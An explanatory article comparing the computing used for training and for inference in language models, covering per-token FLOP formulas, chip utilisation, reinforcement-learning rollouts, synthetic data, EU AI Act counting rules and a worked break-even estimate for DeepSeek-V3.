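# Training and inference: which takes more of AI's computing, and why the recurring cost of training may keep pace

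## How training and inference use computing

AI developers use computing to train models and to run them. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model, usually for weeks or months, until its output is good enough. Running the model with those numbers fixed is called inference, and it happens every time someone puts a question to a chatbot. A developer trains a given model once, while millions of people may use it every day. Whether all that use takes far more computing than training depends partly on business decisions, such as how soon the developer trains a replacement. It also depends on how much computing a model needs to learn from a piece of text, compared with reading or writing the same piece.

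### Operations per token

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, arranged in large tables (matrices). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and documented in some detail, has 405 billion parameters. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the forward pass, it turns a token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another to produce a probability for every token that could come next. This work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The H100, the Nvidia chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, according to Nvidia.

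In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that training takes three times as much, or 6N. The extra computing is for the backward pass. After comparing the model's prediction with the actual next token, software works back through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error.

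A chapter of an online textbook that researchers wrote at Google DeepMind, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives the factor of three. Going forward, a layer multiplies its inputs by its matrix of parameters. Going backward, it needs two multiplications of the same size. One yields the effect of each parameter on the error, which the software uses to update the parameters. The other yields the effect of the layer's inputs on the error, and the layer before needs that result to carry the calculation further back. Training thus takes three large multiplications where inference takes one:

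Training: about 6 × N × D FLOP, where D is the number of training tokens

Inference: about 2 × N FLOP for each token read or written

For Llama 3.1 405B that means 2.43 trillion FLOP per token in training and 810 billion per token in use.

Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more computing as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time. The textbook chapter puts the ratio of attention to all the other arithmetic at roughly T/8W, where T is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers representing each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. At 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for the main part of its training, the ratio is about 6%. Nvidia's count for this model at this length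 is 9% above 6N, which is close enough for most purposes. At 131,072 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, attention takes about as much computing as everything else combined, so the simple formulas give only about half the true figure. Vocabulary size requires a further correction, which matters mainly in small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a version of the formula that includes both terms, which shrink relative to 2N as models grow.

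Mixture-of-experts models need a different adjustment. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. N should therefore count only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through. Using the total parameter count overstates the arithmetic, sometimes many times over. According to Nvidia, pretraining of the most advanced models has converged on the mixture-of-experts design.

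### Why writing text leaves chips underused

A FLOP count alone doesn't determine a job's cost, because no accelerator works at its peak speed all the time. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports training utilisation of 43% on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384, and 38% after the move to very long texts. Text generation tends to have lower utilisation because of memory constraints.

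A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can multiply by it. This hardly matters in training. Meta's software put 16 million tokens through the model at each step, so the chip used each parameter it fetched for a great many multiplications. Reading a user's prompt is similar, since all of its tokens are available from the start. But when the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the model has to produce them one at a time, and the chip must fetch the parameters again for every new token.

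Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time this takes on one chip with short texts. Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, sets the time per token equal to whichever of these is larger:

Memory time: bytes per parameter × N ÷ memory speed

Arithmetic time: 2 × N × number of users served at once ÷ arithmetic speed

The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. An H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so fetching the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a single user takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip serving one user therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

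The remedy is to serve many users at once, so that they share each fetch of the model's weights. On an H100, memory access and arithmetic take equal time at about 300 simultaneous users. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives a figure of 240 for one of Google's TPUs. Batches this large are hard to reach in practice, because there may not be enough requests at once and a larger batch makes each user wait longer for each token. That wait is not a concern in training.

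Each conversation also has its own cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from processing the whole text again for every new token. Users can share the parameters but not their caches, and the chip has to read every cache at every step. The textbook gives the example of Llama 2 13B, an older model, running on eight TPUs. The parameters take up 26 gigabytes, and the cache for one conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up another 6.7. Serving 16 users instead of one raises total output from about 200 tokens per second to 788. Even if the caches for 240 users fitted in memory, which they do not, output would reach only 964. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. If each cache were a fifth of the size, the same chips could serve 64 users and produce about 3,750 tokens per second.

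In another technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. Erdil estimates that this can halve the time per token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses few of the parameters, but different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses an eighth of the experts, Erdil's formula, which treats the routing as random, implies that a batch of 32 users will still need almost 99% of the experts' parameters to be read from memory. The 2N estimate is then a poor guide to how long generation takes. Training these models also requires chips to pass tokens to one another constantly, and Nvidia describes this communication as increasingly what limits speed.

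All of this makes the three-to-one ratio between training and inference a weaker guide to chip time, though it still holds for FLOP. If a chip achieves only a third of its training utilisation when it generates text, each generated token takes as much chip time as a training token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* compares operation counts and lists inference's tighter memory limits among the factors it leaves out for simplicity.

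### What a training run costs

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding, in part through reinforcement learning, where the model learns from graded attempts at tasks. The final training run is the run that produces the released model, both stages included. Its cost is a plain product:

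Cost = accelerators × hours × price per accelerator-hour

Outsiders often know the FLOP but not the accelerator-hours, which they can calculate by dividing the FLOP by the chip's peak speed, the utilisation and the 3,600 seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did this for two Chinese developers. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining, with lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because so much of it consists of generating text. These ranges are wide, and halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost, so a single figure for a model's cost in a news story may be very uncertain.

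The method can be checked against Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the inputs and the result. Meta pretrained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run should have taken about 27 million H100-hours. Meta reports 30.84 million in *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model card for the whole Llama 3.1 family.

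That is a decent match for such a crude formula. By Nvidia's count, attention would explain a little over half of the gap. Stoppages probably explain some of the rest. Meta's engineers logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. Post-training may also contribute, if the model card's total includes it.

At $2 per hour, the price Erdil assumes for an H100, the run would have cost about $62 million. Denain and Wu's price range gives $46 million to $93 million. These figures estimate what the computing would have cost to rent, but Meta used its own chips. They also exclude the two smaller models in the family, which took another 8.5 million hours between them, and the experiments that came before any of these runs.

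### From hundreds of accelerators to more than 100,000

Documented training jobs vary widely in size. The smaller ones include several 512-GPU jobs that Nvidia (2026) reported for MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a cluster takes to train a model to a set standard. One of these jobs trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small, openly available model from OpenAI. These short speed tests show what a cluster of that size can do in minutes, not what it takes to build a product.

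Training Meta's first large Llama model, from 2023, took about three weeks on 2,048 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts the run's utilisation at 49%.

The newest very large training run on record produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI said the run used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas and was its largest so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

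| Job | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, speed test (2026) | 512 GB300 | about 63 |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100 | about 1 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100 | 30.84 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell | at least 2.4 million per day at full use |

Counting chips understates the growth in computing, because chips get faster. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 30 times the accelerator-hours of LLaMA 65B but about 70 times the FLOP. More recently, Nvidia reported 1,648 trillion FLOP per second from each GB300 chip in pretraining DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, about four times the 400 trillion or so that Meta got from each H100. This is only a rough guide to how much better the chip is, because the models differ and the number formats may too. To compare across generations, analysts often convert a quantity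 of accelerators into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

The total cost of training Astra can't be calculated from these reports, because neither Axios nor PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) gives the length of the run. At the H100 price of $2 per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, and Grace Blackwell chips probably rent for more because they are newer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang, who heads Nvidia, wrote that there were already plans to bring 400,000 online.

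## What counts as training and what counts as inference

A developer uses its chips for final training runs and for answering customers, but also to test ideas it later abandons, generate text for training other models, and run coding agents for its own staff. This work can be sorted by operation (whether the parameters change) or by purpose (whether the aim is to make a model or to use one), and the two methods often classify the same work differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that the lack of a standard method leaves open which activities belong in a count of computing.

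### Four quantities

Four terms cover most of what developers do with their chips:

- The final training run, as before, is the one that produces a released model.
- Development compute is all the computing that goes into creating models: final runs, experiments, data generation and runs that the developer abandons.
- Serving is inference for users outside the developer, whether or not they pay.
- Internal inference is inference that the developer does for itself, for example to test a model or to help staff write code.

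These quantities overlap, so adding them all together would count some compute twice. Development compute includes final runs and most internal inference. It excludes internal inference unrelated to making models, such as when a developer's lawyers use its chatbot to summarise a contract. A developer's total is development compute plus serving, plus a presumably small amount for this other internal use.

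"Training" can mean either final runs or all development compute, and the choice determines whether OpenAI spent more on training or on inference in 2024. Epoch AI collected press reports that put the company's inference spending at $1.8 billion. Denain and Wu put its development compute at about $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to final runs. Inference cost more than three times as much as the final runs, but little more than a third as much as development.

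A model's final training run can also take less computing than its predecessor's even when its development as a whole takes more. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final run very likely took less computing than GPT-4.5's. The total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

Comparing inference with the final training run shows how long a model must stay in service before its use has taken more computing than that run. Total development compute is the better measure for finding out whether the industry's chips mostly make models or mostly run them, because it includes the experiments needed to produce a model.

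### Inside a step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest activity to sort by operation, because every step contains both training and inference. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes their setup in enough detail to follow one step.

The step begins with generation. The software picks 48 problems and has the current model attempt each one 16 times, which gives 768 attempts, or rollouts. A rollout can run to about 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that comes before the answer. The parameters stay fixed during generation. The chip is doing ordinary inference, producing one token after another, with the same memory bottleneck as a chatbot's reply.

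A program then grades each rollout by comparing its final answer with the correct one and assigning a score of +1 or −1. For coding tasks, it runs the code against a set of tests. Where no program can check the result, developers can use another model to grade it, which adds more inference.

To update the model, the software first compares each rollout's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so a correct attempt scores 1.5 above it and a wrong one 0.5 below. A forward and a backward pass then adjust the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, and the computing that produced them is wasted. Khatri and colleagues reduced this waste by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The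 chips that generate rollouts then receive the new parameters, and the cycle starts again.

Because the model keeps changing, old rollouts soon stop being useful and the software has to generate new ones. Pretraining doesn't require this step, since the model learns from text that already exists.

### How the work divides between generating and updating

Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, so if the software trains once on every rollout, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations.

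Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of their 80 GPUs to generation and only 16 to updates. If the two groups kept pace, each generating chip did about a twelfth as much arithmetic as each updating chip. The gap was probably somewhat smaller, because the software didn't train on every rollout.

Other systems use the same chips for both jobs in turn, so the division can be measured by the time each job takes. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which generation took from 70% to more than 90% of each step. In their own tests, it took 49% with fairly short responses and 58% with longer reasoning. The share depends on the length of the rollouts, so no single figure will apply to every developer.

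Part of the trouble is that rollouts differ in length, and in the simplest systems the update can't begin until the longest has finished. *BatchGen* (2026) examines the final stage of generation, when at most eight rollouts remain, each already longer than 40,000 tokens. This stage took 30 to 80% of the generation time, and on average at least half of the GPUs were idle during it. In a training run analysed in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), GPUs spent about half their time waiting for the slowest worker. *TIDE* (2026) counts both idle time and inefficient generation, and finds that together they waste 17 to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step on its workloads.

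Developers can recover much of this by overlapping generation and updating. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues preferred, the generating chips never stop, and they switch to new parameters as soon as these arrive, even in the middle of a rollout. The model therefore learns partly from attempts by versions of itself that are up to eight updates behind. Gholipour and colleagues list one overlapping system that made each step 10.7 times faster for a model of 405 billion parameters. Because gains can be this large, any figure for the utilisation of reinforcement learning may soon be out of date.

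For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their study, but give 1 to 10% in the appendix. Neither range is a measurement. The discrepancy matters because the same number of operations costs 20 times as much at 1% utilisation as at 20%.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then used 100,000 GPU-hours to post-train its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the computing for pretraining. They also used 100,000 GPU-hours, on newer chips, for one reinforcement learning run of their own 8-billion-parameter model, and more than 400,000 for their whole study.

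The largest developers went much further. Khatri and colleagues, citing the companies' own announcements, report that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Two tenfold increases would bring it from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount as pretraining. Epoch AI expected that pace to last not much more than a year, because further increases at that rate would then require multiplying the whole training budget.

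Outsiders can't easily check how far this has gone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about how it divided its computing. Even for DeepSeek, the figures vary. For R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, the study refers to a split of 80% for pretraining and 20% for fine-tuning, a much larger fine-tuning share than the 3.75% for R1-Zero.

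AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used 54 trillion FLOP to search for each move and 0.1 trillion to learn from it. Sorting by operation would classify 99.8% of its training compute as inference, although nobody outside the developer was using the program. This is a strong reason to sort by purpose and to count rollouts as part of the final training run.

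Erben and colleagues propose a test under which computing counts towards a model's training if it changes the model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition, so they count as training.

### Text that one model writes for another

Developers also use models to write training material, known as synthetic data. For example, a large model might produce a million worked solutions that a smaller model then learns from. Producing them is inference, because the large model's parameters don't change, but its purpose is to develop the smaller model. People disagree about whether to count this computing as part of the smaller model's final training run.

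The dispute matters legally in the European Union. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and puts extra duties on its developer. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They are not binding, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it will follow them when it enforces the Act.

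Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out of the count because any number of models can learn from the same text, just as they can from human writing. They concede that the Act mentions synthetic data among the things to count. The European Commission includes synthetic data unless it is publicly accessible. It also counts rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count.

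That can make a great difference. Suppose the large model has T parameters and the small one S, and the developer keeps a fraction k of the tokens and trains on each of them once. Then:

Generation ÷ training = T ÷ (3 × k × S)

If the model that generates the training data is the same size as the model trained on it, and the developer keeps every token, generation takes a third as much computing as training. If the generating model is ten times the size and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 33 times as much computing as training. A small model whose final training run took little computing may therefore have needed far more to generate its training data.

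Epoch AI asks whether the computing used to train the large model should also count towards the smaller one, and the Commission says it should not. The question matters less for development compute, as long as the total includes each run only once. Training the large model was a final run of its own if the developer released that model, and still belongs to development compute if not.

Sometimes the model that generates training data and the model trained on it belong to different companies. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Anthropic was serving outside requests, while MiniMax was generating training data on someone else's chips. Anyone counting the whole industry's computing has to classify those exchanges as either serving or data generation, and a count by developer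 would normally attribute them to Anthropic.

The Commission also excludes safety tests, other evaluations, and experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". Erben and colleagues exclude experimental runs too. What both definitions count is therefore much closer to the compute for the final run than to development compute. The definitions are meant to identify powerful models, and a figure that a developer reports under them may omit most of the compute that went into creating the model.

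### Agents that do research

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to test a new training method. The agent reads the existing code, writes a script, starts ten small training runs and studies the results. The computing used to run the agent is internal inference, and the computing used for the ten runs is training. Both count as development compute, because their purpose is to produce a better model.

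If a customer's staff gave the same agent the same task, its tokens would count as serving. The chips would do identical work, so one could tell the two apart only from the developer's records of who made each request. A developer's inference can therefore grow without any extra customer requests, because its own researchers delegate more.

The Commission's guidelines exclude exploratory research that leads to more efficient training through lessons learnt by humans. But an agent might find an improvement and write it into the training code without any human learning the lesson. The wording doesn't settle whether the exclusion would still apply, though the most natural reading seems to be that the agent's work should be treated like a human researcher's experiments.

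### Chats that become training data

When someone uses a chatbot for free, the developer may later train on the conversation. The chat itself still counts as serving, because it answered the user and would have used the same computing if the developer had thrown the text away. Only the later training counts as development.

If, however, the software produces a second answer solely to ask the user which is better, that answer is made for training and belongs to development compute. The Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention user chats, but its rule on private synthetic data, read literally, could cover every chatbot reply that a developer trains on. That would count a good deal of serving as training, which probably no one intended.

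### Models that run on a partner's chips

Cloud companies also sell access to other companies' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, for instance. Answering a customer's request counts as serving wherever it runs, but it is less clear whether it counts as the cloud company's serving or the model developer's.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two arrangements between AI developers and the partners that serve their models. Anthropic books all the revenue from Claude on its partners' platforms, gives the partners a share, and pays for the chips. OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's platform and didn't pay for the chips. Since April 2026, it has received no share of that revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its figures for Anthropic include serving by partners, while those for OpenAI probably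 don't. It estimates that including or excluding this serving could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

This can change which side is larger. If a developer devotes 60% of its own computing to development and 40% to serving, and a partner serves the model on chips amounting to a quarter of the developer's, serving rises from 40 units out of 100 to 65 out of 125, or 52%. An estimate of how much computing people's use of a model takes should include the partner's chips. An account of how the developer divides its own resources should leave them out, because the developer can't move them from serving to research.

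### Operations, chip-hours, dollars and watts

Analysts who agree on the categories may still measure them in different units. Operations measure the arithmetic that chips perform. Chip-hours measure the chips' time, whether they are busy or idle. Dollar figures also depend on the price of each chip-hour. Electrical power, usually given in gigawatts, measures the size of a fleet at a given moment but not what its chips are doing.

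An invented developer shows how far operations and dollars can diverge. All its chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an H100, and cost $2 an hour. One hour at full speed would give 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over a year, the developer's chips do the following work:

| Activity | Chip-hours | Cost | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run: pretraining and updates | 40 million | $80 million | 40% | 5.76 × 10²⁵ |
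| Final run: rollouts | 40 million | $80 million | 5% | 0.72 × 10²⁵ |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 80 million | $160 million | 25% | 7.20 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving | 160 million | $320 million | 10% | 5.76 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 320 million | $640 million | | 19.44 × 10²⁵ |

Serving accounts for half of the cost but only 30% of the FLOP. The final run costs half as much as serving but uses about an eighth more FLOP. Classifying the work by type of operation groups rollouts with serving, which widens the gap between the shares of cost and FLOP. Rollouts and serving together make up 62.5% of the cost and exactly a third of the FLOP.

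If the developer's engineers then doubled the utilisation of the chips that serve requests, the same requests would need half the chip-hours. Serving would fall from a half to a third of total spending, although users would notice no difference and the number of operations would stay the same. Inference's share of spending can therefore fall even if people aren't using AI less.

Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of development compute when it is measured in operations than when it is measured in dollars.

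Number formats also complicate the comparison. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. Under the Commission's rule, all operations count equally, whatever the format. If a developer trains in 16 bits and serves in 8, an hour of serving counts for twice as many operations as an hour of training at the same utilisation. This could partly offset the low utilisation of serving.

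Power figures are useful because companies sometimes disclose them when they disclose little else. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this figure and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate a fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud computing spending was 1.64 million. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

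Comparisons between companies are less reliable. According to a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, Anthropic had about 75% of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's cloud spending during the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and so paid for it for only part of the year. It also uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may be cheaper, and some of the Amazon chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest.

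Peak speed can also understate how much a fleet has improved. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for the inference that AI agents need had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

These measures of fleet size don't show how the chips' time is split between development and serving, and the split may change from hour to hour. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that generates training rollouts on serving GPUs when they have spare capacity. In such a system, a chip may process a customer's request and then help train the next model, while the number of chips and the data centre's rated power stay the same.

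## How much use equals one training run

Every day that a model serves users adds to its total inference, while the computing for its final training run stays fixed. Serving therefore overtakes the run eventually, provided the model stays in use, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of when. Setting the FLOP for serving T tokens equal to the FLOP for training N parameters on D tokens gives:

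2 × N × T = 6 × N × D

T = 3 × D

This T is the break-even volume, the number of tokens a model must serve to use as much computing as its final training run did. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, reaches it after serving 46.8 trillion.

The model's size doesn't affect the break-even volume, because a larger model takes proportionally more computing per token in both training and inference. Two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 show this. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. Pretraining V4-Pro took nearly four times as many FLOP as V4-Flash, but their break-even volumes are almost the same, at 99 trillion and 96 trillion tokens.

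How long inference takes to use as much computing as training depends on daily traffic. Epoch AI made a rough comparison for OpenAI, using chief executive Sam Altman's figure of about 100 billion generated tokens a day and a typical training set of about 10 trillion tokens. On those numbers, break-even takes 300 days.

### Corrections to the rule of three

The rule counts operations. To compare chip time instead, divide each side by the utilisation that the chips achieve in that job:

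T = 3 × D × (serving utilisation ÷ training utilisation)

If serving achieves half the utilisation of training, it uses as much chip time as the training run after 1.5 × D tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. The less efficient the serving, the sooner it reaches this point, because each token takes more chip time.

Cached input pushes the date back. When a user sends the tenth message in a conversation, the model needs the previous nine as well, but the server may still have them in the conversation's cache. Token counts often include this cached text as input, although it takes very little new computing. For the break-even calculation, T should cover only the output and the input that the model actually processed:

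T = input × (1 − hit rate) + output

The hit rate is the share of input tokens that come from the cache. *Improving Hit Ratios in LLM Serving* (Gao, Simchi-Levi and Yao, 2026) cites reported rates of about 95% for V4-Pro and 91% for V4-Flash. Agents also reuse most of their input, because they send a growing record of their work back to the model at each step. In the theorem-proving runs in *h1* (2026), the hit rate exceeded 90% for most models, but was 79% for GPT-5.5 and between 55% and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At a 95% hit rate, the model has to process only 50 billion of every trillion input tokens anew.

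The server still has to store and fetch cached tokens, and each new token's attention step takes them into account. Gao and colleagues list November 2026 prices from six developers, which charge 90 to 98% less for cached input than for fresh input. Prices are only a loose guide to cost, but they suggest that ignoring cached tokens causes a smaller error than counting them in full.

Longer texts take more computing per token in both training and inference. DeepSeek-V3, the developer's main model from December 2024, was trained mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then went through two short phases with sequences of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Based on the step counts and batch sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), those two phases covered about 126 billion tokens. They took 119,000 chip-hours, which is about five times as much chip time per token as the rest of pretraining.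 If users' conversations run longer than the training sequences, break-even comes sooner than the rule suggests. Newer designs weaken this effect. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, despite having more active parameters.

The last correction is for post-training. If post-training takes p times as much chip time as pretraining, the chip-time break-even volume is multiplied by 1 + p. For a model whose reinforcement learning takes as much chip time as its pretraining, the volume doubles. Post-training can also involve models that users never see. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The specialists' training counts toward p because the released model depends on it.

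### DeepSeek-V3 by tokens, chip-hours and dollars

DeepSeek is unusual in having published figures for both training and inference. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The technical report gives 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.576 million.

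The serving figures come from an overview that DeepSeek posted in early 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. They cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, and combine V3 with R1, the reasoning model built on it. The two models received 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Excluding the cached tokens, the chips had to process 434 billion. The service used an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight H800 chips, for a total of 43,536 chip-hours. ThePrint's report on DeepSeek's post gives the same daily cost, $87,072, again at $2 per chip-hour.

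| Measure | To match the training run | Serving per day | Days to break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 44.4 trillion (3 × 14.8 trillion) | 434 billion | 102 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 43,536 | 64 |
| Dollars | $5.576 million | $87,072 | 64 |

The last two rows agree because DeepSeek priced a chip-hour at $2 for both training and serving, so the dollar figure is not independent evidence. The rows would differ if, for example, the company had trained on cheaper chips than it used for serving.

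DeepSeek's own speeds explain most of the gap between 102 days and 64. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion training tokens a day, or about 1,540 per second on each chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) calculates the corresponding speeds for inference. The last column below converts each speed into a share of the chip's 16-bit peak, using 6N operations per token for training and 2N for inference, and leaving out attention.

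| Job | Tokens per second per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 1,540 | 35% |
| Reading uncached input | 4,026 | 30% |
| Writing output | 1,850 | 14% |

At equal utilisation, reading and writing would both run three times as fast as training. Reading comes close, but writing is only 1.2 times as fast. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which analyses a model of the same dimensions, finds the usual cause: writing involves far fewer operations for each byte the chip fetches from memory, about 11 when serving 64 users at once, compared with on the order of 1,000 for reading. DeepSeek used the same number formats in training and in service, so the formats don't distort the comparison.

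These speeds provide a check on the daily total. At 4,026 tokens per second, reading 266 billion uncached tokens takes about 18,400 chip-hours. At 1,850 tokens per second, writing 168 billion tokens takes about 25,200. The sum is within 0.1% of the 43,536 chip-hours calculated from the number of nodes. Written tokens made up 39% of the tokens processed but took 58% of the chip time.

Serving took as much chip time as the whole training run after 27.8 trillion tokens, counting input and output tokens together. That is 1.9 times the number of tokens in the training set, instead of three times.

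Attention, which the simple rule ignores, explains part of the shortfall. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the 6N formula. In service, each output token had an average of 4,989 tokens before it, more than twice the average in training. If attention uses the same compute per earlier token in service as in training, an output token took roughly 97 billion FLOP rather than 74 billion. Applying that figure to all 434 billion tokens cuts the estimate from 102 days to 88, which closes a little over a third of the gap. Memory limits and idle chips probably account for most of the rest.

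Without the correction for cached input, the token method would give 57 days. This is close to the chip-hour result only because counting cached text in full roughly offsets the inefficiency of writing. The two errors won't cancel in general. If DeepSeek's cache hit rate had been 95%, as reported for V4-Pro, the same traffic would have contained 198 billion processed tokens a day, and break-even by tokens would have taken 224 days.

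### How far to trust the 64 days

The serving figures cover a single day, soon after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and traffic may have been higher or lower in other months. The service used 278 nodes at its peak, but DeepSeek moved nodes to research and training when demand fell at night, so the average is the right number to use.

A bigger complication is that the traffic covers two models. R1 was built on V3's pretraining, so it is reasonable to compare their combined traffic with that run, but R1 also needed its own training. Counting the 100,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, would add only about two days of use. The overview doesn't give each model's share of the traffic, so it can't show how long V3 alone took to match the run. If V3 used half the chip time, it would have needed 128 days.

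DeepSeek's engineers also worked hard to make serving efficient, and many developers would do worse. Zhao and colleagues report that V3's cache uses 70 kilobytes per token of text, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so more conversations fit in memory at once. To generate text, DeepSeek spreads the model's experts over 144 chips, so that each expert receives enough tokens to make fetching its parameters worthwhile.

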